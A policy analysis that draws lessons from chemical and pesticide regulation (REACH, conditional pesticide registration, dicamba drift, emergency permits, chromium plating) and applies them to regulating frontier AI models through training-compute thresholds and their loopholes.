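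The Commission drafted the revision in September 2025, and its internal review board rejected the draft the same month. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose it. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that she cited companies' need for legal certainty, and describes pressure from member states, particularly Germany. The Commission will instead amend the technical annexes, which it can do without the Parliament. The amendments could still ask for more data on low-tonnage substances, but changes to the registration procedure and registration for polymers appear to be ruled out. A 2026 paper from the Council of the European Union called the annexes a realistic route to improvements but acknowledged a large compliance gap on imports.

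### Selling first and testing later

The EPA judges every pesticide before sale, but it can grant a conditional registration, which lets a company start selling while some data are still missing.

Congress created conditional registration in 1978 to fix a problem with its 1972 pesticide law, which barred the EPA from registering a pesticide without enough data to show that it would not cause unreasonable harm. As scientific standards rose, the EPA had to reject copies of existing pesticides for lacking studies that nobody had required of the originals, which stayed on sale. EPA's *Conditional Pesticide Registration* calls this unfair. Rejecting the copies also did nothing for safety, since farmers could still buy the same chemical from the original supplier.

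The EPA can now grant a conditional registration on three grounds:

- The product meets FIFRA's test of similarity to a registered one. The company must supply the missing data by the time its established competitor has to.
- The company wants to add a new use to a registered product. It must have satisfactory data on that use, and the change must not significantly increase the risk.
- The product contains a new active ingredient, and the EPA imposed a data requirement too recently for the company to have met it. The product must cause no unreasonable harm in the meantime, and its use must be in the public interest.

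Companies usually get one to four years to send the missing data. The EPA can cancel the registration if they do not.

In 2010 an environmental group accused the EPA of overusing conditional registration and losing track of the results. The agency's database seemed to support the accusation. It listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations (69%) as conditional, and more than 2,100 had apparently been conditional for 20 years.

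GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) found that these figures were wrong and that nobody knew the correct ones. Staff had no way to change a registration in the database from conditional to unconditional after the company had sent its data. They had also used the "conditional" label for other things, such as approvals that depended on a change to a product's warning text. Officials would have had to go through the paper files to find the true number.

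The auditors also could not tell whether companies had submitted the data. The database did not flag missed deadlines or studies that nobody had reviewed, so a company could have sold a pesticide for years without sending the data it had promised. EPA officials replied that they would normally notice a gap during other work, for example when a company asked to change its registration. GAO thought this too haphazard because it depends on the company contacting EPA again.

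None of this proves that conditional registration let dangerous products onto the market. The EPA argued that copies and new uses, which made up most of the genuine cases, met the same safety standard as any other pesticide. Its officials remembered late data leading to minor changes but could not recall any cancellations. That could mean the first decisions were sound, but it is weak evidence because there was no reliable record of which studies came in.

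The EPA began quarterly reviews of proposed conditional registrations in 2010 and finished new database codes in 2013. Congress also funded better tracking. The agency now publishes the status of conditional registrations since 2000 for new active ingredients, but not for copies or new uses.

### The cost of registration

ECHA had 596 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €138.7 million for the year. About €109 million of that was for REACH and the EU's chemical labelling law. Fees from companies covered roughly a quarter of the €109 million, and most of the remainder came from the EU budget. ECHA's total budget also pays for its work under other laws, such as those on biocides and drinking water.

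Evaluation, which includes compliance checks, took 84 staff and €17.0 million, about an eighth of ECHA's spending. The agency planned to conclude 200 full checks in 2025 but concluded 190, and blamed the shortfall on staffing changes and computer problems.

Companies paid €26.9 million in registration and update fees in 2025. ECHA issued 5,877 invoices under REACH, averaging about €5,300 each. Companies must also pay for tests, their share of other companies' data and the people who prepare the dossier, but those costs do not appear in ECHA's accounts.

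Small companies pay lower fees, and until now they have declared their own size. ECHA checked 408 of these declarations in 2025. It collected about €0.6 million in unpaid fees and another €0.6 million in charges from companies that had not qualified for the discount. From February 2027 a new process will verify a company's size in advance.

The timing of fees also matters. Companies mostly pay ECHA once, when they register, so its income is hard to predict and old dossiers bring in no money for rechecking them. US pesticide companies pay an annual fee to keep their registrations. This fee raised $22 million in the 2012 financial year and helps pay for reviews of existing products, which the EPA must carry out every 15 years. The agency also used some of the money to start building its tracking system.

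### Relying on the company's own data

Companies supply what they must in order to sell. REACH requires a complete dossier before a company can enter the market, and ECHA now refuses only about 1% of the dossiers it decides on. The faults are concentrated where a company can submit an argument instead of a test. This need not involve bad faith, because a company that sincerely believes its product is safe will also tend to find a test unnecessary, and the completeness check gives it no reason to reconsider.

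Most companies produced the missing data when ECHA ordered them to, so the main shortage was of people to read the files. Because there are so few frontier AI developers, their regulator might receive only a few dozen files a year and could review them all in full, whereas ECHA has to pick a few hundred from tens of thousands.

A "no data, no market" rule for AI would still depend on tests that the developer had designed and run. The mismatch that the German reviewers found in test material could also arise in AI, because a developer could submit results from an earlier version of the model than the one it deploys. It could also argue that last year's results cover this year's model, much as chemical companies use data from similar substances. ECHA can use chemical structure to help judge such an argument, but an AI regulator has no comparable measure of similarity, so it would have more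 reason to require new tests or to run some itself.

Conditional approval would carry a particular risk in AI because models change and spread quickly. Pesticide companies get one to four years to send missing data, which is longer than most models stay at the frontier. By the time the results arrived, the developer could have replaced the model, or other people could have copied its weights. If a law did allow late data, the approval should lapse automatically on a fixed date. The developer would then have to supply the missing results to keep its approval, and the regulator would not need a perfect database to notice that they were late.

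## Did use-specific approvals keep products within their approved uses?

The tests in a dossier describe a product under conditions its maker chose, but the harm it does depends on how people use it. Neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides, can poison bees when farmers use them in open fields but endanger few bees in closed greenhouses. A use-specific approval can allow greenhouse use and forbid field use, whereas a rule about the substance alone must allow or ban both.

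The drawback of use-specific approvals is that safety depends on every buyer keeping to the approved uses, and a farmer whose crop is failing has a strong reason not to.

### Dicamba

American farmers have used the weedkiller dicamba since the 1960s, mostly on bare fields in late winter or early spring. It kills most broadleaf plants, including soybeans, fruit trees and oaks. Wind carries droplets off the field during spraying, and in hot weather dicamba can turn to vapour days later and travel a mile or more. Early spraying limited the damage because few crops had come up and the weather was cool.

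Many weeds then became resistant to glyphosate, the most popular weedkiller. Monsanto responded by engineering soybeans and cotton that survive dicamba, an old weedkiller, so that farmers could spray it "over the top" of a growing crop. Farmers would now be spraying it in summer, when their neighbours' plants were in leaf.

Two agencies had to clear the new system. The Department of Agriculture cleared the seeds in 2015, and Monsanto sold them for the 2016 season, before the EPA had approved any dicamba product for spraying over them. Farmers planted about 1.7 million acres of the soybeans. Some reportedly sprayed them illegally with older, more volatile dicamba, according to Judge William Fletcher's opinion in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), the federal appeals court ruling that struck down the EPA's later approvals.

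In late 2016 the EPA approved three less volatile products for two years in 34 states. It expected the limits on the label, such as a maximum wind speed, to "eliminate any offsite exposures". The evidence included Monsanto's own trials on two small fields, 3.4 acres in Georgia and 9.6 acres in Texas. The company had not made the product available for independent studies.

Farmers planted 27 million acres of the tolerant crops in 2017 and sprayed almost 8 million pounds of dicamba on growing soybeans. Over the previous five years, they had used an average of 537,000 pounds a year on soybeans. University weed scientists estimated that drift damaged about 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 2017, or 4% of the national crop. State agencies investigated 2,708 complaints.

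The EPA tightened the label for 2018, but in the eight largest soybean states complaints fell only from 1,287 to 1,064. The agency then extended the approvals for two more years with a stricter, forty-page label. For example, farmers could spray only in winds of 3 to 10 miles an hour, and never when the wind was blowing towards a neighbour's sensitive crops.

Few days met all the conditions. Two specialists at Purdue University calculated that farmers at one Indiana site could have sprayed legally for only 47 hours in June 2018, even under the earlier, looser label. Only two days offered a full eight-hour shift. A Kentucky farmer with sensitive crops on every side of a field told the EPA that nobody could ever spray it legally, because the label required some wind and any wind would blow towards one of those crops. The farmer also said that violators saw the fines as a cost of doing business.

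Not all applicators agreed. In a 2018 survey by the Illinois Fertilizer and Chemical Association, about 66% of respondents said their operators had been able to follow the label effectively, and another 28% said they could most of the time. The respondents were commercial firms describing their own compliance, so the true rate was probably lower. But if most were honest, some of the damage came from spraying that followed the label.

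The appeals court struck down the approvals in June 2020. It found that the EPA had understated the damage and had ignored strong evidence that farmers would not follow the label. The ruling came in the middle of the growing season, and the EPA let farmers use up existing stocks until 31 July (Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, *Ninth Circuit Vacates EPA's Approval of Three Dicamba-Based Herbicides*, 2020).

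That October the EPA approved over-the-top spraying again, this time for five years and with more restrictions. The EPA received about 3,500 incident reports from the 2021 season, alleging damage to more than a million acres of soybeans, and found little change in the number, severity or spread of incidents despite the new restrictions. These reports left out most of the damage. EPA's *Dicamba 2021 Report on Dicamba Incidents* cites an earlier estimate that the agency hears of about one incident for every 25 that farmers report in a Department of Agriculture survey.

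A second court struck down the new approvals in February 2024. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona held that the EPA had approved a new use without the public notice and comment period that FIFRA requires. DTN's *Court Vacates Dicamba Registrations* (2024) quotes the court's criticism of the agency's "circular approach to assessing risk". The EPA never assessed the damage drift would do if its restrictions failed, because it was so confident they would work.

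### Dicamba in 2026

Over-the-top dicamba had no approval for the 2024 and 2025 seasons, although the EPA again allowed some use of existing stocks in 2024. The agency approved it for the fourth time on 6 February 2026. The approval is conditional and expires on 6 February 2028, according to the National Agricultural Law Center.

The EPA calls the new restrictions the strongest it has ever placed on this use. They halve the amount of dicamba a farmer may apply in a year, to one pound an acre, and double the dose of an additive that reduces evaporation. Farmers may not spray if the forecast for that day or the next reaches 95°F. If the forecast is between 85°F and 95°F, they may treat at most half of their untreated acres in a county.

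These temperature limits replace the calendar cut-offs on earlier labels, as Southern Ag Today's *OTT Dicamba Returns, Prompting Lawsuits* (2026) explains. They follow the chemistry more closely, because heat makes dicamba evaporate. But they are harder to enforce, because an inspector checking the 50% rule needs the forecast and a record of which acres the farmer had already treated. With a calendar cut-off, anyone can see that a neighbour is spraying after 30 June.

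National Family Farm Coalition (2026), one of the groups that won the earlier cases, sued again two weeks after the approval. It argues that the new label is in many ways looser than the old ones, since farmers can now spray in July and August and no longer have to leave a 100-foot buffer for endangered species. In September another of the plaintiffs, the Center for Biological Diversity, published government records about how the EPA had chosen the restrictions. Its *Documents* (2026) reports that the agency gave Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, a range of options, and that the final restrictions closely resemble those Bayer picked in May 2025. It is normal to consult a manufacturer on what is practical, but Bayer also gains from weaker limits.

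Defenders of the approval argue that growers need dicamba to control resistant weeds. Palmer amaranth can grow three inches a day, and the EPA accepts cotton growers' argument that their other tools no longer control it. The appeals court itself found ample evidence that dicamba helps with resistant weeds. Growers also complain about the lawsuits. North Dakota Department of Agriculture (2024) called the 2024 ruling "a crushing blow" because many farmers had already decided what to plant. The National Cotton Council, in Cotton Grower's *EPA Announces Reapproval of Dicamba Products*, supports label requirements that are "workable in the field".

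In 2018, Monsanto also blamed much of the reported damage on other weedkillers, including older dicamba products that farmers had sprayed on nearby corn. Illegal use of unapproved dicamba over the tolerant crops does not seem to explain much of it either. Feedstuffs' *Further EPA dicamba restrictions could be coming* reports that the EPA found, based on a 2020 survey, that such misuse may have occurred on a small percentage of the acres planted with those crops. Farmers may not admit in a survey to breaking the law, but the approved products probably caused a large part of the damage.

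### State limits and lawsuits

Some states added their own limits for 2018, which allows a rough comparison. Fletcher gives these figures for complaints of dicamba damage:

| State | Extra limits in 2018 | Complaints in 2017 | Complaints in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | No spraying after 20 June or above 85°F | 250 | 29 |
| Arkansas | No spraying from 16 April to 31 October | 986 | 200 |
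| Illinois | None | 245 | 330 |

Arkansas had effectively banned the new use, yet it still received 200 complaints. Minnesota's result is more encouraging, because farmers there could still spray early in the season. Illinois later adopted similar limits, and its Department of Agriculture reported that complaints had fallen for two seasons.

Other states had less success. A timeline from the Office of Indiana State Chemist (2022), the state's pesticide regulator, shows that complaints did not fall significantly in most states in 2019, despite some extra restrictions. In 2020 Indiana and a few other states set a 20 June cut-off, and complaints fell in some states but not all. Complaints can fall even if drift does not, because farmers who fear drift may buy tolerant seed, which leaves fewer fields for dicamba to damage. The Arizona court described this as a drawback of the approval, since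 it pushes farmers towards one company's seeds.

Farmers whose crops are damaged have trouble getting redress. John Williams manages a vegetable farm in Illinois that lost peppers and tomatoes three summers in a row. In Illinois Public Media's *Pesticides can drift for miles, injuring plants* (2026), Williams complained that the state can hold someone accountable only if the spraying was on a neighbouring property. Vapour that has travelled for miles could have come from any of dozens of farms.

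People harmed by a pesticide can also sue its manufacturer. In 2020 a Missouri jury awarded $15 million in damages to the owners of the state's largest peach farm, finding Monsanto and BASF liable for negligent design and failure to warn, according to Michigan Public's *A potent weedkiller can drift for miles, killing crops and trees* (2026). The US Supreme Court partly narrowed this option in June 2026, when it ruled in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that plaintiffs cannot use state law to demand warnings that differ from the label the EPA approved. The National Agricultural Law Center's overview of pesticide law gives failure-to-warn claims as the example of such a demand. Design claims may survive because they do not necessarily depend on the label. But the ruling makes the EPA's judgement of the label more important, and courts had twice found its judgement on dicamba unlawful.

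### Emergency permits

Monsanto had to wait for the EPA to approve the new use of dicamba. In an emergency, Section 18 of FIFRA lets the EPA temporarily permit an unapproved use of a pesticide if a state or federal agency asks. The permission covers a defined area and lasts up to one year for an ordinary pest outbreak or a threat to public health, up to three years for a quarantine against an invading pest, and up to 15 days for a crisis. The EPA aims to decide within 45 days, which is far too short for the full set of tests.

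The weakness of these permits is that states can get them for the same emergency every year. In 2019 the Center for Biological Diversity counted ten states that had received emergency permits for sulfoxaflor, an insecticide toxic to bees, for at least four years in a row. A pest that returns every summer is a normal farming problem, which the ordinary approval process exists to handle. The EPA's inspector general found in 2018 that the agency had no measure of how well the emergency process protected health and the environment. The argument for the permits is that resistant or newly arrived pests can destroy a crop long before a company finishes its studies, and that the EPA often already has data on the chemical from its approved uses.

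European law has a similar exception. Article 53 of Regulation 1107/2009 lets a member state authorise a pesticide for up to 120 days if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". In 2018 the EU banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides because of the risk to bees. Several governments then used Article 53 to let farmers keep planting sugar beet seeds coated with these insecticides. The 120-day limit did little to restrict their use, since a farmer sows the seeds once and the insecticide stays in the soil and the plant for months.

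Environmental groups and a beekeeper challenged Belgium's permits. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in case C-162/21, that a state cannot use Article 53 to allow seeds coated with a pesticide if the EU has expressly banned that use. Within days, France dropped its plan for another year of permits. The ruling leaves many other emergency permits unaffected because they cover products the EU has never expressly banned.

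Sugar beet growers had a serious case for the exception, because aphids spread virus yellows, a disease that badly damaged the French crop in 2020. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed 17 of the permits in 2021 and found all of them justified, either because farmers had no alternative or because the pests might become resistant to the alternatives. That answers the charge that governments invented the emergencies. But a government that applies the test honestly will grant the permit every year until someone develops an alternative, and each permit makes developing one less urgent.

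### Coated seeds in the United States

Coated seeds fall under pesticide law in the EU but are mostly exempt from it in the United States. The EPA exempts a "treated article" from registration if the pesticide in it is registered for that purpose and protects the article itself. The exemption suits paint containing a fungicide that stops the paint from going mouldy, and the EPA also applies it to seeds.

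As a plant grows from a seed coated with insecticide, it draws some of the chemical into its leaves and pollen, and the rest stays in the soil or washes away. US farmers plant most of their corn with neonicotinoid coatings, across tens of millions of acres. Under the exemption, the company that coats the seed counts as using a pesticide, but the farmer who plants it does not. The regulator had defined the "use" as ending at the seed factory, before most of the exposure takes place, so the farmers were breaking no rule and enforcement had not failed.

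The exemption also makes the use hard to measure. The US Geological Survey publishes estimates of pesticide use on farms but has left out seed coatings since 2015, when its supplier stopped providing the data.

Disposal was another gap, because the people who approved the pesticide coatings had been thinking of seeds that farmers would plant. AltEn, an ethanol plant in Mead, Nebraska, took in unwanted coated seed as a cheap raw material. This left large heaps of waste that contained too much pesticide to be used as animal feed, and in 2021 the state ordered the plant to stop operating.

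The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, asked the EPA in 2017 to end the exemption for coated seeds. The EPA refused in 2022, arguing that it already assesses the risks of planting the seed when it registers the coating, and that the coating's label requires instructions on the seed bag. Seed companies also say that a coating puts less insecticide on each acre than spraying and exposes fewer workers to it. The EPA's argument covers the risks it foresaw, but instructions on a bag are weak if a farmer can ignore them without breaking pesticide law. The agency seemed to accept part of this point in 2023, when it asked for comments on a possible rule against using coated seed in ways the instructions forbid.

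### Chromium trioxide

Use-specific approval also exists in industry. Under REACH, the EU can place a very dangerous substance on a list, after which nobody may use it without authorisation. Applicants must describe each use and show either that they control the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Chromium trioxide, which manufacturers use for hard or shiny chrome plating, causes lung cancer in workers who breathe it and has been on the list since 2013.

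Many small firms do plating, and few of them could afford their own application. REACH lets a supplier apply on behalf of its customers, so a group of importers and suppliers submitted one application for most of the industry. The application divided the work into six broad uses, such as "functional chrome plating". One such use covered parts for aircraft, printing rollers and car engines, plated in workshops with very different equipment and ventilation.

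ECHA's scientific committee warned that the exposure data came from too few sites to represent all of these workshops. The European Commission granted most of the authorisation anyway in December 2020. It limited the main uses to cases where the product needed certain properties, such as hardness or resistance to corrosion, so each plating firm had to judge whether it qualified. It also told the companies to collect better exposure data.

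The European Parliament sued the Commission, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of the authorisation in case C-144/21. It held that the Commission had to finish assessing the risk before granting the authorisation, and could not make up for missing data by attaching conditions. The judges kept the authorisation in force for up to a year so that the industry would not have to stop work immediately.

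The Commission argued in its defence that it had acknowledged the uncertainty and responded with strict conditions and an early review. Platers added that some aircraft parts had no safe substitute for chrome, and that refusing approval would move the work outside the EU. Both points have some force, but neither justifies approving a workshop without knowing how much of the chemical its workers breathe.

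Many firms then applied separately, which gave ECHA more narrow applications than it could quickly handle. The joint application had avoided that workload but was too vague to assess. In September 2023 the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a general restriction instead. The agency's April 2025 proposal would ban this family of chromium compounds except in listed types of use, which would have to meet limits on workers' exposure and on emissions. ECHA estimated that the restriction could prevent up to 195 cancer cases a year.

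The change moves the burden of proof from companies to public authorities. *Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship* (Kostić and Koekkoek, 2025), by two Dutch members of parliament, explains that a company seeking authorisation must show that its use is safe, whereas a public authority must show that a restriction is necessary. Unlike authorisation, a restriction can also cover imported goods. The Commission planned to rely more on restrictions in general, partly because decisions under the current procedures take several years. For chromium, a restriction would replace a judgement about each firm's purpose with a limit on airborne chromium, which an inspector can measure in any workshop.

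### The cost of approving uses

Bringing a new pesticide ingredient to market takes about 12 years and costs about $300 million, according to a 2024 study by the consultancy AgbioInvestor for the industry's trade association. The $300 million covers the search for the chemical and early research as well as safety tests, so regulation accounts for only part of it. The EPA's own fee for reviewing a new ingredient for food crops is about $1 million. In 2022 Congress raised the total annual fees on existing products to $42 million.

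Even with the money, the EPA has not kept up with its reviews. In May 2025 it reported more than 12,000 overdue pesticide reviews and said it would assign over 130 specialists to clear these and a smaller backlog of industrial chemicals. Disputed uses add to the agency's work. The EPA has made four rounds of decisions on over-the-top dicamba since 2016, and opponents have challenged every one in court.

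The EPA has also fallen behind on its 15-year reviews of registered pesticides. Congress gave it until October 2022 to finish the first round for older products, then extended the deadline to October 2026. The agency began 2026 with important reviews still open, including the one for glyphosate. A late review doesn't affect sales, because the old registration and its approved uses stay in force until the EPA changes them. The makers of dicamba, by contrast, will lose their approval in February 2028 unless the EPA acts.

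### When use limits held

Limits on use worked best where an outsider could see a breach. Checking compliance with Minnesota's ban on spraying after 20 June required neither a wind gauge nor access to a farmer's records, and complaints there fell by almost 90%. The mixed results elsewhere suggest that an easily checked limit is not enough if the approved use itself causes damage. If spray drifts from a field even though the farmer has followed every instruction, the approval is at fault, and more inspectors would not fix the problem.

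Users also need to be able to comply and still do the job. Allowing only 47 hours of legal spraying in a month when farmers need to control weeds encourages them to break the label's rules. The EPA made this problem worse each time it added conditions after a bad season. Fewer and simpler limits, or a refusal, would have been easier to enforce.

Control at the point of sale was more reliable than control in the field. Once the EU's court had ruled against emergency permits for banned seed coatings, governments only had to stop a few seed companies from selling coated seeds. Monsanto sold dicamba-tolerant seeds in 2016, a season before it was legal to spray dicamba on the growing crop, so farmers could spray illegally without killing their plants. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has more control than any seed company, since it can see what customers ask for and cut them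 off, but it gives up that control if it publishes the weights.

Finally, the regulator has to know what a use involves before approving it. The chromium authorisation grouped workshops whose exposure nobody had measured, and the treated article exemption left out the planting of the seed. Better enforcement could not have kept either product within safe limits, because neither approval had established what those limits were.

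## How well does regulating the training run work?

A law on training runs can apply while the developer is still planning the model, months before there is a product and limits on its use can protect people. Lawmakers have mostly used the run to decide which models a law covers, usually based on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. They have attached most of the duties to the finished model.

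US Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in October 2023, came closer to regulating the training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that companies had to tell the government about ongoing or planned work on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies also had to report how they protected the weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

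### Why count compute?

Heim and Koessler's case for compute starts from scaling laws, which relate the compute used to train a model to its loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a version in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 10%. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable and therefore to pose greater risk.

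Compute has other practical advantages besides being known in advance. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves out small organisations, because a run of that size cost about $100 million at 2024 estimates. A developer that stays under a threshold by using the same method with less compute will generally get a weaker model, which tends to reduce the risk. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's secrets.

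Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates and capability tests are closer than compute to what regulators care about, but both are much harder to carry out than measuring compute. They therefore recommend compute as a first filter to trigger notification and testing. They think the test results, rather than compute, should normally determine which safeguards a model needs.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article by Matteo Pistillo and others, reaches a similar conclusion and adds that some abilities appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly correct answers. The article argues, however, that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. Sudden jumps are a good reason to test every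 large new model, but they make it hard to say how much compute it takes for a model to become dangerous.

### The EU threshold

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly meaning a risk of large-scale harm from very capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold qualifies, and change the threshold as technology changes. The provider of a qualifying model must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

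The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the act's recitals, which explain its reasoning, a provider can know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold, because large runs take planning.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and the active ones are those the model uses on any one token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. The total is therefore:

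6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 10% below the EU threshold. If the developer then does reinforcement learning and other training that uses another 20% as much compute, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Under the recitals, the total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples that a model writes), provided they happen before deployment. A developer that planned the later training from the start would have to notify the Commission early. If it decided on the extra training only after pre-training, the two weeks would run from that decision.

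Crossing the threshold changes the model's legal position far more than its abilities. Under the scaling law above, using the extra 20% for pre-training would have cut the loss by less than 3%. Any numerical threshold has this problem, but it matters less if crossing leads to tests rather than a ban.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Companies may further train a model that another company developed. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU rules could apply to companies that modify a model as well as to its original developer. A regulator then needs a way to tell a small adjustment from a new model.

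The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 reportedly use one third of the original model's training compute as a guide for deciding when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. In the example, one third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A second company that added the extra 20% would use only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would not become the provider under that test, even though the model's total compute had passed 10^25 FLOP.

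California's vetoed S.B. 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. But Pistillo and Villalobos point out that this would have applied only if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so heavy fine-tuning of a 10^25 FLOP model apparently would not have counted.

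They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or added up over several. Adding up the rounds matters because if three companies in turn each add 20% to the compute of the model they receive, the total grows by 73%, but none of them passes a one-third test measured against the previous version.

### What counts as training?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts about where one model ends and another begins also apply to counting training compute. A regulator has to decide whether to count failed runs, small trial runs, the compute another model used to write the training data, and the compute used to train a teacher model before distillation. Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. The model has to produce many attempts at a task before the software can reward the good ones, and producing them is both inference and part of training.

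There is no agreed standard for counting training compute. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out test runs and later improvements. The AI Act counts more than this, so its total can be higher than the published estimate for the same model.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measuring compute was not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% error is equivalent to about seven weeks of growth. An error of that size matters little to a researcher tracking the industry, but it could change whether the law applies to a company at 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

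They also advised regulators to count only the compute used in pre-training, because scaling laws described only pre-training, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and many companies fine-tuned the same model. But they acknowledged that improvements made after pre-training could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

Later evidence counts against their advice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, examined figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 and found little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pre-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A rule that counted only pre-training would have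 captured little of that progress.

### Gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways in which a model can become more capable than its counted compute suggests. Their estimates date from December 2024:

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A measurable improvement once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it above 15% |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Allow for a saving of up to 10 times |
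| Expanding a trained model into a larger one | 20% to 76% less training compute | Allow for that saving |
| Using more inference compute | 100 to 1,000 times more inference saves a factor of about 100 in training | Take inference into account |

The 14.4% figure comes from the scaling law. Loss varies by about 1% by chance, so they looked for a 2% fall to be confident that the improvement was real. Compute has to rise by 14.4% to reduce loss by that much, since 1.144 to the power of −0.15 is 0.98. They chose a share this large partly to avoid regulating ordinary users of fine-tuning. Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and no regulator could follow them all. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 15% would be $15 million, which only a large organisation could afford.

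The weakness of the 15% rule is that it treats fine-tuning as more pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which extra training worth 0.1% to 1% of the original compute greatly improved a model's results on some tasks. Their rule would screen out thousands of trivial changes but miss small changes with large effects.

Estimates of how much compute model reuse saves vary widely. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. In another, a student model took one-fiftieth of the compute used to train its teacher model. The first figure is more useful to a regulator because it compares models with equal performance. Neither the executive order nor the AI Act made clear whether a teacher's compute counts towards the student's total if the teacher was below the threshold.

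Inference makes the largest difference. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Few people would pay for that much inference on everyday questions, but someone might for a single valuable answer. Measuring training compute more accurately cannot solve this problem, because the user decides how much inference compute to use after the training run is over.

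All these numbers are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that most came from experiments that weren't designed to measure compute savings. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold rewards developers for getting under it even if their models are no safer. Heim and Koessler think deliberate avoidance is difficult, because using less compute with the same method produces a weaker model. But developers adopt cheaper methods anyway to save money, so a model can fall below the threshold without anyone trying to avoid the law.

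### How many models would the law cover?

At the end of 2024, about 20 known models were above 10^25 FLOP and none were above 10^26. By April 2025 the estimates were about 30 and two. Kumar and Manning forecast how many would cross each threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made similar forecasts for 10^26:

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Middle | High |
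|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the bounds of a 90% confidence interval, while Epoch AI's come from scenarios with slower and faster growth in the industry. Kumar and Manning assume that the compute available for AI will grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. Neither forecast fully covers modified models. Epoch AI, for example, counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further, but a law might count them separately.

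A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, even if the number of companies at the frontier stays the same. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks raised this objection to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thinks the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups. The forecasts support his concern. If 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million in 2024, then 10^25 cost roughly $10 million, which a well-funded startup could already pay, and compute keeps getting cheaper.

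One alternative is a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would meet this definition from 2025 to 2028, a number a small agency could plan for. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether the law would cover its model, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold. As the threshold rose, new models could also fall outside the law even if they were as dangerous as models it had previously covered.

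### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. These figures cast doubt on the 10^26 threshold. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a clarification on Twitter that Kaplan's compute figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models released that year.

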